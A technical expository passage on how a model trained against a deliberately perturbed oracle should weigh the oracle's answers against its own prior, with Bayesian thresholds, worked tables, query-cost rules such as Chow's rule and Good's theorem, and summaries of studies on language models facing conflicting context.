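The next table shows how much the prior matters when there are two plans and the perturbation rate is 10%. A model that uses only the oracle's answer reports 90% for whichever plan the oracle names, and one that also uses its prior reports the posterior.

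| Prior accuracy | 0-1 loss: prior only | 0-1 loss: oracle only | 0-1 loss: both | Log loss: prior only | Log loss: oracle only | Log loss: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Compared with using only the more reliable source, combining the two lowers log loss in every row but never lowers 0-1 loss. When the model's prior puts 95% on one answer, the oracle should never change the model's choice, but using the oracle's answer still cuts log loss by about 40%. Squared loss follows the same pattern as log loss. With a prior accuracy of 0.9, it is 0.09 with either source alone and about 0.055 with both.

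If training rewards only the final choice, a model gains nothing from reading the oracle's answer once its confidence exceeds 1 − ε on every case. Under log loss, the model still gains from reading the answer until it is certain or the answer carries no information.

When the oracle's answer is a number, such as a rating for a single plan, the model has to give a number back. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) shows that the best number to give depends on the loss. It is the mean of the forecaster's distribution under squared error and the median under absolute error. In a simulation of a volatile asset, a forecaster who always predicted 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error than one who knew the true process and reported its mean.

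Suppose plans have an average rating of 50, the model knows nothing else about the plan, and trainers replace a tenth of the oracle's ratings with those of other plans chosen at random. The oracle shows 80. This rating is genuine with probability 0.9, so the mean of the plan's true rating is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77, and a model trained on squared error should report 77. The median is still 80, because the true rating is exactly 80 with probability greater than one half. A model trained on absolute error should therefore repeat the oracle's rating at any perturbation rate below one half.

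Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, trained small transformers on a problem of this kind. Each task was to predict a number that depended on five hidden coefficients, and a description in the prompt indicated values for them. With probability p the description matched the task, and otherwise it was irrelevant. They show that, with no worked examples in the prompt, the best prediction under squared error gives the description a weight of exactly p, which corresponds to 1 − ε here. For fairly precise descriptions, the trained networks' weights were about 1.01, 0.98 and 0.88 when p was 1, 0.99 and 0.9.

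The gain from partial weight was small, however. When one description in ten was irrelevant, trusting every description fully instead of giving it a weight of 0.9 raised the error only about 5% above the best achievable. Ignoring the descriptions would have made the error five times the best achievable. Partial weight helps much more when the model's own prior is strong, as in the table above, because the prior then adds useful information.

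### Biographies with altered facts

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to truth-scored training with a chosen perturbation rate. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. Each training document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. The model could predict the first mention of a fact only from memory (what its weights had stored), but at the second mention it could also copy the fact from earlier in the document. Memory corresponds to the learned prior, and the earlier paragraph corresponds to the oracle.

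Kim and colleagues then replaced each fact in the first paragraph about each person with a random alternative 1%, 5% or 10% of the time, and left the second paragraph true. The loss at the second mention therefore compared the model's prediction with the truth, even when the earlier text was wrong.

To test which source the model relied on, the researchers gave it a paragraph with false facts about someone it had seen in training and had it complete a sentence about that person. When no facts were altered in training, the model learned to copy before it learned to remember, and it still followed the false paragraph after its memory had become almost perfect. With 1% of the facts altered, it also copied at first but shifted towards memory as its recall improved, and the shift came sooner at higher rates.

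The alterations also had a side effect on questions about people who had never appeared in training. Kim and colleagues asked these questions with a true paragraph about the person in the prompt, so the model could have answered every one correctly by copying. In one version of the training data, every person appeared equally often. In another, the second most common person appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, so a few people appeared very often and most only rarely. The table gives the accuracy on unfamiliar people at the end of training.

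| Altered facts | Everyone equally frequent | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Under equal frequencies, the models had largely lost the ability to use the paragraph. Under Bayes' rule, they should still use it for an unfamiliar person, because a model with no information about the answer should follow any source that is right 90% of the time. But the training loss measures only the cases in the training data, where every person eventually became familiar, so being unable to use the paragraph raised the loss very little.

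Kim and colleagues suggest that the copying mechanism decayed from lack of use. In the 1% model, attention shifted during training from the facts in the paragraph to the person's name, even for people the model had never seen. Skewing how often each person appeared kept some people unfamiliar throughout training, so copying stayed useful. With much less skew, the ability to copy declined again, and with much more, the model never learned to recall facts from memory.

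The heating model could fail in the same way if it trained on the same hundred buildings until it had memorized them. It might then ignore the oracle on a new building, where the oracle's answer would help most. Trainers can reduce this risk by continuing to add unfamiliar buildings.

### How well the threshold fits

Kim and colleagues attribute the shift to an "effective ceiling" that the alterations put on how reliable copying can be. Once memory is more accurate than that ceiling, the model increasingly relies on memory instead. Copying is right with probability 1 − ε, so their ceiling is the threshold derived above. They didn't derive it from Bayes' rule, but several of their results fall on the side of the threshold that the rule predicts.

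When asked about people from the training data with no paragraph to copy from, the model trained without altered facts gave the correct fact an average probability of 0.998. This is below its threshold of 1, and the model followed the paragraph when it had one. With 1% of facts altered, the average was 0.997, above the threshold of 0.99, and the model preferred memory. Under skewed frequencies, the model shifted to memory for the 5% of people who appeared most often but kept following the paragraph for the rarest 5%. It followed the paragraph even in some cases where it could have recalled the right fact unaided, as a model should if its confidence is below 1 − ε. The faster shift at higher perturbation rates also fits this rule, because a higher rate lowers the threshold.

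The match between 0.997 and 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training loss also covered the first mentions, including the altered ones. A calibrated model asked about a person with no earlier text should therefore give the true fact a probability of only about 0.99. So the measured confidence is not quite the q in the formula, and the gap between it and the threshold is too small to support a conclusion.

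The clearest mismatch is in how preference depends on confidence. Kim and colleagues sorted facts into ten groups by the probability the model assigned them from memory. For a model trained with skewed frequencies and 1% alterations, the preference for memory rose gradually with confidence (fitted slope 0.334). Without alterations the slope was only 0.018, so skewed frequencies alone did not produce the effect.

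The threshold predicts a much sharper change than the experiment found. At a perturbation rate of 1%, a model that always gives the most probable answer should follow the paragraph until its confidence in the remembered fact reaches 0.99, then switch. Log loss makes the switch only slightly more gradual. The posterior probability of the remembered fact is 1% if the model was 50% sure of it, 8% if it was 90% sure, and 50% if it was 99% sure. Under either rule, the model should show almost no preference for memory across most of the range where that preference rose in the experiment.

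Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements. The horizontal scale was the probability of the true fact, which may not be the fact the model rates most probable when the person is badly remembered. Each group also covered a tenth of the scale, so the highest group mixed facts on both sides of the threshold. But neither problem explains a steady rise through the middle of the scale. The experiment supports the direction of the rule but gives no good reason to expect a trained network to switch at exactly 1 − ε.

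Models trained on ordinary text can't settle the question, because nobody knows how often that text contradicts itself, but they do show a similar sequence. Kim and colleagues tested false statements about capital cities on snapshots taken throughout the training of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The models first came to prefer the statement in the prompt, then shifted towards what they had memorized, and the largest models shifted furthest.

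Later training can reverse a model's preference between its memory and the prompt. Before fine-tuning on instruction-following data, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the capital it remembered 87% of the time and the false one from the prompt 5% of the time. After fine-tuning, it gave them 18% and 78% of the time. This fine-tuning changed much more than the rate of contradictions, so Kim and colleagues also varied that rate alone in their biography models, using 1,000 people and 500 further training steps. A model first trained with 1% alterations relied on memory less after further training on unaltered text. A model first trained without alterations relied on memory more after further training with them, especially for facts it was confident about, and the effect was stronger with 10% alterations than with 1%.

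## How the plausibility of an altered answer changes its weight

The threshold of 1 − ε assumed that trainers choose replacements uniformly and that the model assigns equal probability to all the rival answers. Real priors are rarely that even. A heating model might assign one rival plan a substantial probability and another almost none. Whether it should switch then depends on which plan the oracle names and how the trainers choose wrong answers. The calculations below keep truth-scored training, free queries and a perturbation rate of 10%, and vary only the perturbation distribution ν. At first they also assume that ν is known to the model.

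### A likely rival and an unlikely one

Suppose the heating model has ten plans, A to J. It gives plan A a probability of 80%, plan B 10%, plans I and J 0.1% each, and the other six about 1.6% each. When trainers alter an answer, they pick one of the nine wrong plans at random, so ν is 1/9 for each.

The oracle's answer multiplies the odds of the plan it names against A by 0.9 / (0.1 × 1/9) = 81, whichever rival it names. This raises B's odds from 1:8 to about 10:1 and J's from 1:800 to about 1:10, so the model should follow the oracle if it names B but stay with A if it names J. The named plan and A are equally likely when the named plan's prior probability is 0.8/81, or about 1%.

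Over 100,000 choices, the oracle names B 10,000 times, and B is the best plan in 9,000 of them. It names J 1,200 times, but J is the best plan in only 90 of them. In another 889, the best plan was A and the trainers replaced it with J. The trainers show J as a wrong answer about as often as they show B, but J is the best plan only a hundredth as often.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the general rule in logarithms. When a Bayesian reader sees an answer, the reader's log-odds on that answer rise by the sum of two terms. The first, log((1 − ε)/ε), depends only on the source's reliability. The second, −log ν(o | û), is larger the less often the source makes that particular mistake. A single number can therefore describe how far to trust the source only if its errors are uniform.

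The next table compares four ways of choosing the wrong plan. In every row, copying the oracle is wrong 10% of the time and ignoring it is wrong 20% of the time. The last column gives the lowest error rate any policy can reach.

| Wrong plan that trainers show | Probability of B when the oracle names B | Probability of J when the oracle names J | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the nine, at random | 90% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
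| Any of the nine, in proportion to the model's prior | 69% | 68% | 10% |
| Only I or J, equally often | 100% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Always B (or A, if B is best) | 50% | 100% | 10% |

If trainers pick wrong plans in proportion to the model's own prior, every contradiction is about equally credible. When A is best, ν(o | û) is p(o)/(1 − q), so p(o) cancels from the posterior odds, and the earlier threshold of 1 − ε holds however uneven the prior is. The gap between 69% and 68% comes from cases where the best plan was neither A nor the one shown. The best the model can do is match the better of always copying the answer and always ignoring it, so it gains nothing by accepting some contradictions and rejecting others. Trainers could approximate this pattern of errors by sampling wrong answers from the model itself.

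If trainers use only I or J as wrong answers, the model can recognize almost every alteration. Any other plan the oracle names must be right, so altering a tenth of the answers doesn't reduce trust in those plans. When the oracle names I or J, the model should act almost as if it had received no answer, and A is still the best plan 79% of the time.

A quick check can expose alterations in the same way. Kawada and Kellis use the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. If a calculator reports 138, the last digit shows that it is wrong, but 137, which is also wrong, passes that check.

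Alterations that include implausible answers train the model to disregard the answers that contradict it most. Overruling the oracle on J barely raises the training loss, because J is the best plan in only 100 of 100,000 training choices. But if the model favours A because of a faulty proxy, an answer of J may be exactly the correction the oracle is meant to provide.

Always using B as the altered answer has the opposite effect. The model should give B a probability of only 50% when the oracle names it, but it should trust an answer of J completely, because the trainers never use J as a wrong answer. In truth-scored training, trainers who want the model to heed surprising answers should therefore use plausible answers as the altered ones.

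### Ratings on a scale

Suppose now that the oracle rates a single plan, and that the model's prior for the plan's utility is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². In the simplest case, the oracle's rating o is always the true utility plus normal noise of variance σ². Bayes' rule then weights each source by the inverse of its variance, and the posterior mean is

μ + w(o − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

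If the noise variance equals the prior variance, the model should move halfway from its guess to the rating. The weight w is the same for every rating, so this model moves furthest when the rating is most surprising.

Deliberate alterations behave differently, because most ratings are exact and a few are badly wrong. Suppose the oracle's rating is exact with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the trainers add normal noise of variance s². Computing the posterior mean takes three steps.

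1. Exact ratings vary as much as the utilities do, so they have mean μ and variance τ². Altered ratings have the same mean but a variance of τ² + s². Write f₀(o) and f₁(o) for the two normal densities at the rating shown.
2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rating is exact is r = (1 − ε)f₀(o) / [(1 − ε)f₀(o) + εf₁(o)].
3. If the rating is exact, the utility is o. If it is altered, the best estimate is the Gaussian one, with weight τ²/(τ² + s²). The posterior mean is therefore r·o + (1 − r)[μ + τ²/(τ² + s²)·(o − μ)].

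The table uses μ = 0, τ = 1, s = 5 and ε = 0.1. Its last column shows the best estimate for a model that must give every rating the same weight. The average noise variance is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, so this weight is 1/3.5, or about 0.29.

| Rating shown | Probability that it is exact | Posterior mean | Estimate with constant weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 87% | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 38% | 1.20 | 0.86 |
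| 4 | 2% | 0.23 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.19 | 1.43 |

The model should accept a rating of 1 almost in full and nearly discard a rating of 4. Between these, a higher rating can lower the model's estimate, which peaks at about 1.8 when the oracle's rating is 2.3. When the oracle's rating reaches about 2.8, it becomes more likely to be altered than exact.

The expected squared error is 2.5 for a model that copies every rating, 1 for one that ignores the oracle, 0.71 for one that uses the constant weight, and about 0.20 for one that uses the posterior mean. Most of the improvement over ignoring the oracle therefore comes from adjusting the weight to how plausible each rating is.

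The same arithmetic applies to low ratings. If the oracle rates a plan at −4 because the tenants would freeze, the model should settle on a rating of about −0.23. That is the right response in training, where 98% of such ratings have been altered, but it could be disastrous in the unusually cold winter described earlier.

The earlier example of swapped ratings used a constant weight of 0.9, which would turn a rating of 4 into 3.6 instead of 0.23. Both examples have the same perturbation rate, but in the earlier one the altered ratings come from random other plans and are exactly as spread out as genuine ones, so a surprising rating is no more likely to have been altered than an ordinary one.

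This holds only if the model knows nothing specific about the plan. Suppose utilities vary across plans with a variance of 26, but the model can predict this plan's utility to within a variance of 1. A rating from a random other plan is usually far from that prediction. The best estimate is then 0.97 for a rating of 1 and 0.08 for a rating of 4, even though the trainers are still only swapping ratings.

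### Whether to discard the answer or the prior

Statisticians studied this problem long before language models existed. When an observation is far from what the prior predicts, either the true value is unusual or the observation is badly wrong. Which is more probable depends on whether the prior or the distribution of errors has heavier tails, meaning that it gives more probability to extreme values. In the ratings example, the alterations have heavier tails than the prior, so a surprising rating loses its influence.

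Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 developed the early theory for a single unknown quantity. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review later proofs that, under a suitable model, one of two conflicting sources loses all influence as the two move further apart. They caution that the proofs fall far short of covering the complex models statisticians routinely use, so the theory is only a rough guide to what a neural network will do.

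In the ratings example, the model never completely rejects a rating. However extreme the rating, the model still moves 1/26 of the way towards it, because even an altered rating is the true utility plus noise. If the noise had a Student's t distribution, whose tails shrink much more slowly than a normal distribution's, the rating's effect would shrink to zero as the rating became more extreme. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) treat both kinds of model for data with outliers, the t distribution and the "contaminated normal", which mixes two normal distributions.

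If the prior has heavier tails than the oracle's noise, the model should favor the oracle when the two conflict. Suppose nine plans in ten have utilities drawn from a distribution with a variance of 1, and the tenth is an unusual plan whose utility is drawn from one with a variance of 25. The oracle always adds normal noise with a variance of 1. The model should then estimate a utility of 0.52 from a rating of 1, about 3.0 from a rating of 4, and about 7.7 from a rating of 8. It should accept a larger share of a more surprising rating, because an unusual plan is then a better explanation than an enormous error.

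*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) deliberately uses this effect. It assumes that the data are trustworthy but the prior may not be, and replaces the usual normal priors with heavy-tailed ones. This is meant to give similar results when the prior and data agree, and results that follow the data when they conflict. Designers who want an oracle's answer to outweigh the model's prior in the most extreme conflicts likewise need alterations with lighter tails than that prior.

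### Whether two signals have the same source

People face a version of this problem when they see and hear something at the same time. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because the moving mouth is close enough to the sound to have plausibly produced it. If the puppet were across the room, the illusion would fail. Hearing corresponds to the model's own guess, vision to the oracle's answer, and a flash from an unrelated source to an altered answer.

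Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, tested this with 19 people, who saw brief flashes and heard brief tones at five positions 5° apart. When a flash and a tone came together, the participants reported the position of each. The paper's ideal observer calculates two estimates of each position. The first assumes that both signals have one source and merges them, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The second assumes separate sources and treats each signal on its own. The observer then averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability that its assumption is true, just as the posterior mean does for altered ratings.

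With four fitted parameters, this model explained 97% of the variance in the responses, compared with 56% for a model that always merges the signals. The flash pulled the reported position of the tone less as the two moved apart. The fitted prior probability of a common source was 0.28. The paper's average parameters give a probability of a common source of about 39% when both signals seem to come from straight ahead, and about 8% when they seem to lie 10° from center on opposite sides. If the signals share a source, vision should get about 92% of the weight. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* reviews later experiments and also describes a gradual shift, in which people partly merge signals at intermediate distances.

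Körding and colleagues also explain why people in an earlier experiment pointed slightly away from the light, as if it had repelled them, when they reported separate sources. The ideal observer does the same because hearing is noisy, and it infers separate sources mostly on trials where the tone happened to sound further from the light than it was. Researchers who look only at cases where a trained network rejected the oracle's answer could see similar repulsion where none exists.

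### Language models and unlikely documents

In *ClashEval*, an early study, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how language models respond as an altered answer becomes less plausible. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, news and Olympic records, and gave models a document containing the answer. They then changed that answer to varying degrees. For most numerical answers, they multiplied the true value by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and they shifted years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

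In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered 20 mg without a document. It adopted 30 mg and 45 mg when a document gave those figures, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across the dataset, models followed the document less often when the altered value was further from the truth, and when they had given their own answer a higher probability. On average, each increase of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

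Both trends go in the direction Bayes' rule predicts if errors are spread evenly over plausible and implausible values. The models' level of trust in the documents is harder to defend. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. However, Wu and colleagues note that their dataset contains far more errors than ordinary documents do. A model that expects few errors should accept many of these alterations, so following the document this often is not by itself evidence of poor reasoning.

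A simple correction suggests that the models were still not using all the information they had. Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to its answers with and without the document. Because models were much more confident when they had a document, the researchers converted the probabilities to percentiles and kept whichever answer ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer over a correct document also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

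Later studies found a similar effect in newer models, but only in some tasks. *When to Trust Context* (2025) also alters the answers in documents at four levels, from subtle to blatant. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) compares plausible and implausible contradictions of answers that each model gave consistently. If a model consistently answered that debris from an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible alternative cause was the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one was a dance party.

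When Sun and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time if the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge. Its accuracy fell to 33.7% when the passage contradicted that knowledge plausibly, but only to 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. When the task was to answer from the passage alone, models showed no strong preference for plausible passages, and some were slightly better at copying a sentence from an implausible one. The comparison is imperfect because the plausible passages came from existing datasets, while a language model rewrote passages to produce the implausible ones.

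*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) found that the plausibility of structured data had almost no effect on how faithfully models turned it into text. False data lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. In such a task, as in answer-scored training, the shown answer is the target, so its plausibility doesn't matter.

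Other results fit the Bayesian account less well. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that false passages persuaded models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that change often. A Bayesian reader should be easier to persuade about changing facts, because its memory of them is more likely to be out of date. Augenstein also warns that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject a passage, and that real search results seldom contain conflicts with a model's memory.

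The text around an answer can matter more than the answer itself. Li and colleagues describe models as almost inevitably following a false answer when a coherent paragraph supports it. This could be sensible if coherent paragraphs rarely support false claims in ordinary text, but it also lets someone mislead the model by writing such a paragraph deliberately. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage made models rely on it about as much as adding an explanation did. This is harder to justify, because a second copy of a passage contains no new evidence.

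### When the model has to learn the pattern

So far, we have assumed that ν, the distribution from which the trainers choose wrong answers, is given. In practice, the model has to infer it. For a single query, uncertainty about ν is easy to handle, because the model can average ν(o | û) over the possible distributions, weighting each by its probability.

Using this average makes the model more suspicious. Suppose the model with ten plans doesn't know whether trainers pick wrong plans at random or in proportion to its prior. When A is best, they show J in 11% of alterations under the first pattern and 0.5% under the second. The model should follow J only if the average is below about 1.1%, so it should ignore J if it thinks there is more than a 6% chance that the trainers pick at random. It should follow B under either pattern.

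Truth-scored training lets the model learn ν by counting, since the model eventually sees the truth on every query. A simple estimate starts with one imaginary alteration of A to each wrong plan and adds the real ones. This initially gives each wrong plan 1/9, so the model treats alterations as uniform and does not follow J. After 80 real alterations of A, none of them to J, the estimate for J falls to 1/89, which is just low enough for the model to follow J. The trainers alter A in 8 of every 100 choices, so this takes about 1,000 choices. A network that must learn a separate pattern for each kind of building would need many more choices.

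For numerical ratings, the model may not know the size of the alterations, s. Averaging over several possible values of s mixes narrow and wide normal distributions, which produces heavier tails than a single normal distribution with the same variance. With one standard choice of weights, the result is exactly a Student's t distribution. The model should therefore reject extreme ratings more completely than if it knew s.

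A wrong assumption about ν can increase the loss a lot or hardly at all, depending on which loss is used. Suppose trainers always show B as the wrong answer, but the model assumes that they choose at random. When the oracle names B, the model reports 90% for B, although the correct probability is 50%. B is still the best choice, so the 0-1 loss doesn't change, but squared loss and log loss both penalize the overconfidence. The model also keeps A when the oracle names I or J, even though that answer is then certain to be right. This leads to a wrong choice in fewer than 200 of 100,000 cases, so training on choices alone does little to correct the mistake.

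Kawada and Kellis found that language models adopt a wrong answer more readily the more they already favour it. They show that if such a model responds to each answer in a fixed way, whatever the source's pattern of errors, a source does the most damage by always giving the wrong answer the model most favours. A model that has learned ν can discount the wrong answer that the source keeps giving.

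Without the truth, the model may not be able to learn the pattern. With the original two plans, a prior accuracy of 0.8 and a perturbation rate of 10%, the oracle contradicts the model 26% of the time, instead of the 20% that the model's prior implies for an honest oracle. But an honest oracle would also contradict the model 26% of the time if the model were overconfident and its favourite plan were really best only 74% of the time. The model cannot distinguish these two cases using the oracle's answers alone, even though a contradiction makes the oracle's plan 69% likely to be better in the first case and certain to be better in the second.

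## When a query is worth its cost

In the last two sections, querying the oracle added no loss. If each query adds a loss c, the model has to decide, before receiving the answer, whether to query. The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from seeing the answer before acting, not counting c. The model should query when this value is greater than c.

In the first section's example, the prior was 80% accurate and a tenth of the oracle's answers were altered. Following the oracle instead of the prior cut the errors in 1,000 choices from 200 to 100, so a query is worth an average of 0.1 correct choices. The model should query the oracle if a query costs 0.06 in the same units, and use its prior if it costs 0.15.

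### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never hurts an ideal Bayesian in expectation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof, which compares choosing with and without a query. Without a query, the model must pick the same plan in all 1,000 cases because it can't tell them apart. A query lets it pick one plan when the oracle names A and another when the oracle names B. The table counts the errors.

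| Policy | Errors when the oracle names A (740 cases) | Errors when the oracle names B (260 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Always choose B | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Choose the better plan for each answer | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The last row takes the smaller number from each column, so its total can't be higher than that of any fixed plan. In symbols, write L(a, o) for the expected loss from action a in the cases where the oracle's answer is o, weighted by how often those cases occur. Then

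Σₒ minₐ L(a, o) ≤ minₐ Σₒ L(a, o).

The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every possible answer. This would happen if the model gave plan A a probability of 95%, because A would then have the fewest errors in both columns.

Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why probabilities based on more evidence are a better guide to action. As Torsell recounts, Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931. The off-switch game, which the next section covers, also depends on the value of what another party knows.

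The theorem holds only in expectation. In the table's 1,000 cases, following the oracle corrects 180 wrong choices but spoils 80 right ones. The proof also needs several assumptions, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out:

- The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, or here the lowest expected loss.
- It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- Looking costs nothing, including time and missed opportunities.
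- Looking doesn't affect the facts that determine which action is best.
- The possible observations don't overlap, so the agent knows exactly which one it has made.

Ahmed and Salow describe a surprising case in which the last assumption fails. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points to one of 60 positions. A person who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step either way. Two bets are on offer at 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the position is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, the person should decline both. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the person buys the bet on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so the person does better not to look. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false".

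An oracle's answer is easy to read when it names a plan in plain text, but a partly trained model may not use that answer well. If training scores the model against the truth but alters a tenth of the oracle's answers, a model that is 95% sure of plan A but copies every answer lowers its expected accuracy to 90% by asking. Training would then discourage this model from asking even if queries carried no penalty.

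### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave a simple threshold rule for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and declining costs c. If the system gives its favourite label a probability of q, answering has an expected loss of 1 − q, so it should decline when 1 − q is greater than c, or

q < 1 − c.

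With two classes and a c of 0.2, the system should answer if it gives either class more than 80%, and otherwise decline. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter beyond whether it exceeds 80%, and gives the example of 88% and 96%, which lead to the same decision.

Declining to classify is equivalent to querying a perfect oracle, since the system incurs c and makes no error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule for when to decline no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A heating model that is overconfident about plan A but not plan B would likewise need to query more readily when it favours A.

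The same kind of rule can determine when a small language model should pass a question to a larger, more expensive one. In *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026) look for the cheapest policy that keeps errors below a set limit. The small model answers first, and the system calls the large one only if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. They prove that the best threshold is the lowest one that satisfies the limit, even when the large model also makes mistakes. When it does, passing on more questions doesn't always reduce errors, because the small model may be more reliable on the questions where it is confident. The proof assumes that the two models' errors are independent. In experiments, the policy cut costs by up to 97% while staying within the limit.

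### The two thresholds

When the oracle is imperfect, the rule depends on how trainers score the model. Assume two plans, 0-1 loss, a prior accuracy q of at least one half, and a perturbation rate ε below one half.

In truth-scored training, the model loses 1 − q if it doesn't ask. If it asks, it can follow the answer and lose ε, or keep its own favourite and lose 1 − q. A query is therefore worth 1 − q − ε, or nothing if that number is negative. The model should query when

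c < 1 − ε − q.

This is Chow's rule with ε added to the price, since it can also be written as q < 1 − (c + ε).

In answer-scored training, copying the answer loses nothing. Without asking, the model's best guess is still its favourite plan, which loses qε + (1 − q)(1 − ε), as in the second section. This is the whole value of the query, so the model should query when

c < 1 − q + ε(2q − 1).

Raising the perturbation rate therefore discourages queries in truth-scored training and encourages them in answer-scored training. For a model that is 95% sure, altering a tenth of the answers lowers the value of a query from 0.05 to 0 in truth-scored training and raises it to 0.14 in answer-scored training.

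The next table gives the total loss, including the query cost, when c is 0.06. Bold marks the better policy under each scoring rule.

| Prior accuracy | Perturbation rate | Truth-scored: query and copy | Truth-scored: don't query | Answer-scored: query and copy | Answer-scored: don't query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | **0.06** | 0.30 | **0.06** | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | **0.08** | 0.30 | **0.06** | 0.308 |
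| 0.7 | 0.1 | **0.16** | 0.30 | **0.06** | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.36 | **0.30** | **0.06** | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.06 | **0.05** | 0.06 | **0.05** |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.08 | **0.05** | **0.06** | 0.068 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.16 | **0.05** | **0.06** | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.36 | **0.05** | **0.06** | 0.32 |

A model with a prior accuracy of 0.7 should query under either rule until the perturbation rate reaches 24%. Beyond that rate, it should rely on its own judgment in truth-scored training. A model with a prior accuracy of 0.95 should not query under either rule when no answers are altered. Altering just over 1% of the answers makes querying worthwhile for this model in answer-scored training, but no perturbation rate makes it worthwhile in truth-scored training.

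A third policy, not shown in the table, is to query, weigh the answer against the prior, and sometimes overrule it. With two plans and one level of confidence, this policy is never the best choice when queries cost something. If the prior is strong enough to overrule the oracle, the answer can't change the choice, and the model saves c by not asking.

A model can therefore ignore the oracle by not asking, or by asking and then discarding the answer. At a prior accuracy of 0.95 in truth-scored training, it loses 0.05 the first way and 0.11 the second. Without a query cost, the two losses would be equal, and training would favor neither. Counting queries to measure the model's dependence on the oracle could then badly mislead trainers, because a model that always asked and always discarded the answer would look completely dependent. A better test is to change the oracle's answer and see whether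 the model's choice changes.

In truth-scored training, a model whose confidence varies should query only in some cases. The model in the third section is 99% sure of half its choices and 70% sure of the rest, and a tenth of the answers are altered. With a c of 0.06, its loss is 0.155 if it never asks, 0.115 if it always asks and makes the best use of each answer, and 0.085 if it asks only where it is 70% sure. In answer-scored training it should ask every time, because a query is worth about 0.11, more than c, even where it is 99% sure.

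### Queries under log loss

In answer-scored training with log loss, a query is worth the entropy of the shown answer. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, and equals the average of minus the logarithm of its probability. A model that doesn't query the oracle does best by reporting the probability that each answer will be shown, which makes its expected log loss equal to this entropy. Querying reduces the loss to zero, because the model can then report the shown answer with certainty.

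Suppose the model is certain of the truth, there are K possible answers, and trainers choose replacements uniformly. The model expects to see the true answer with probability 1 − ε and each wrong one with probability ε/(K − 1), so a query is worth

−(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) − ε ln(ε/(K − 1)).

With ten possible answers and a perturbation rate of 10%, a query is worth about 0.54 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) under log loss. With two possible answers, it is worth 0.33 nats, as given in the second section. Under 0-1 loss, it is worth 0.1 either way. Trainers using log loss can therefore make queries more valuable by spreading the same number of alterations over more wrong answers.

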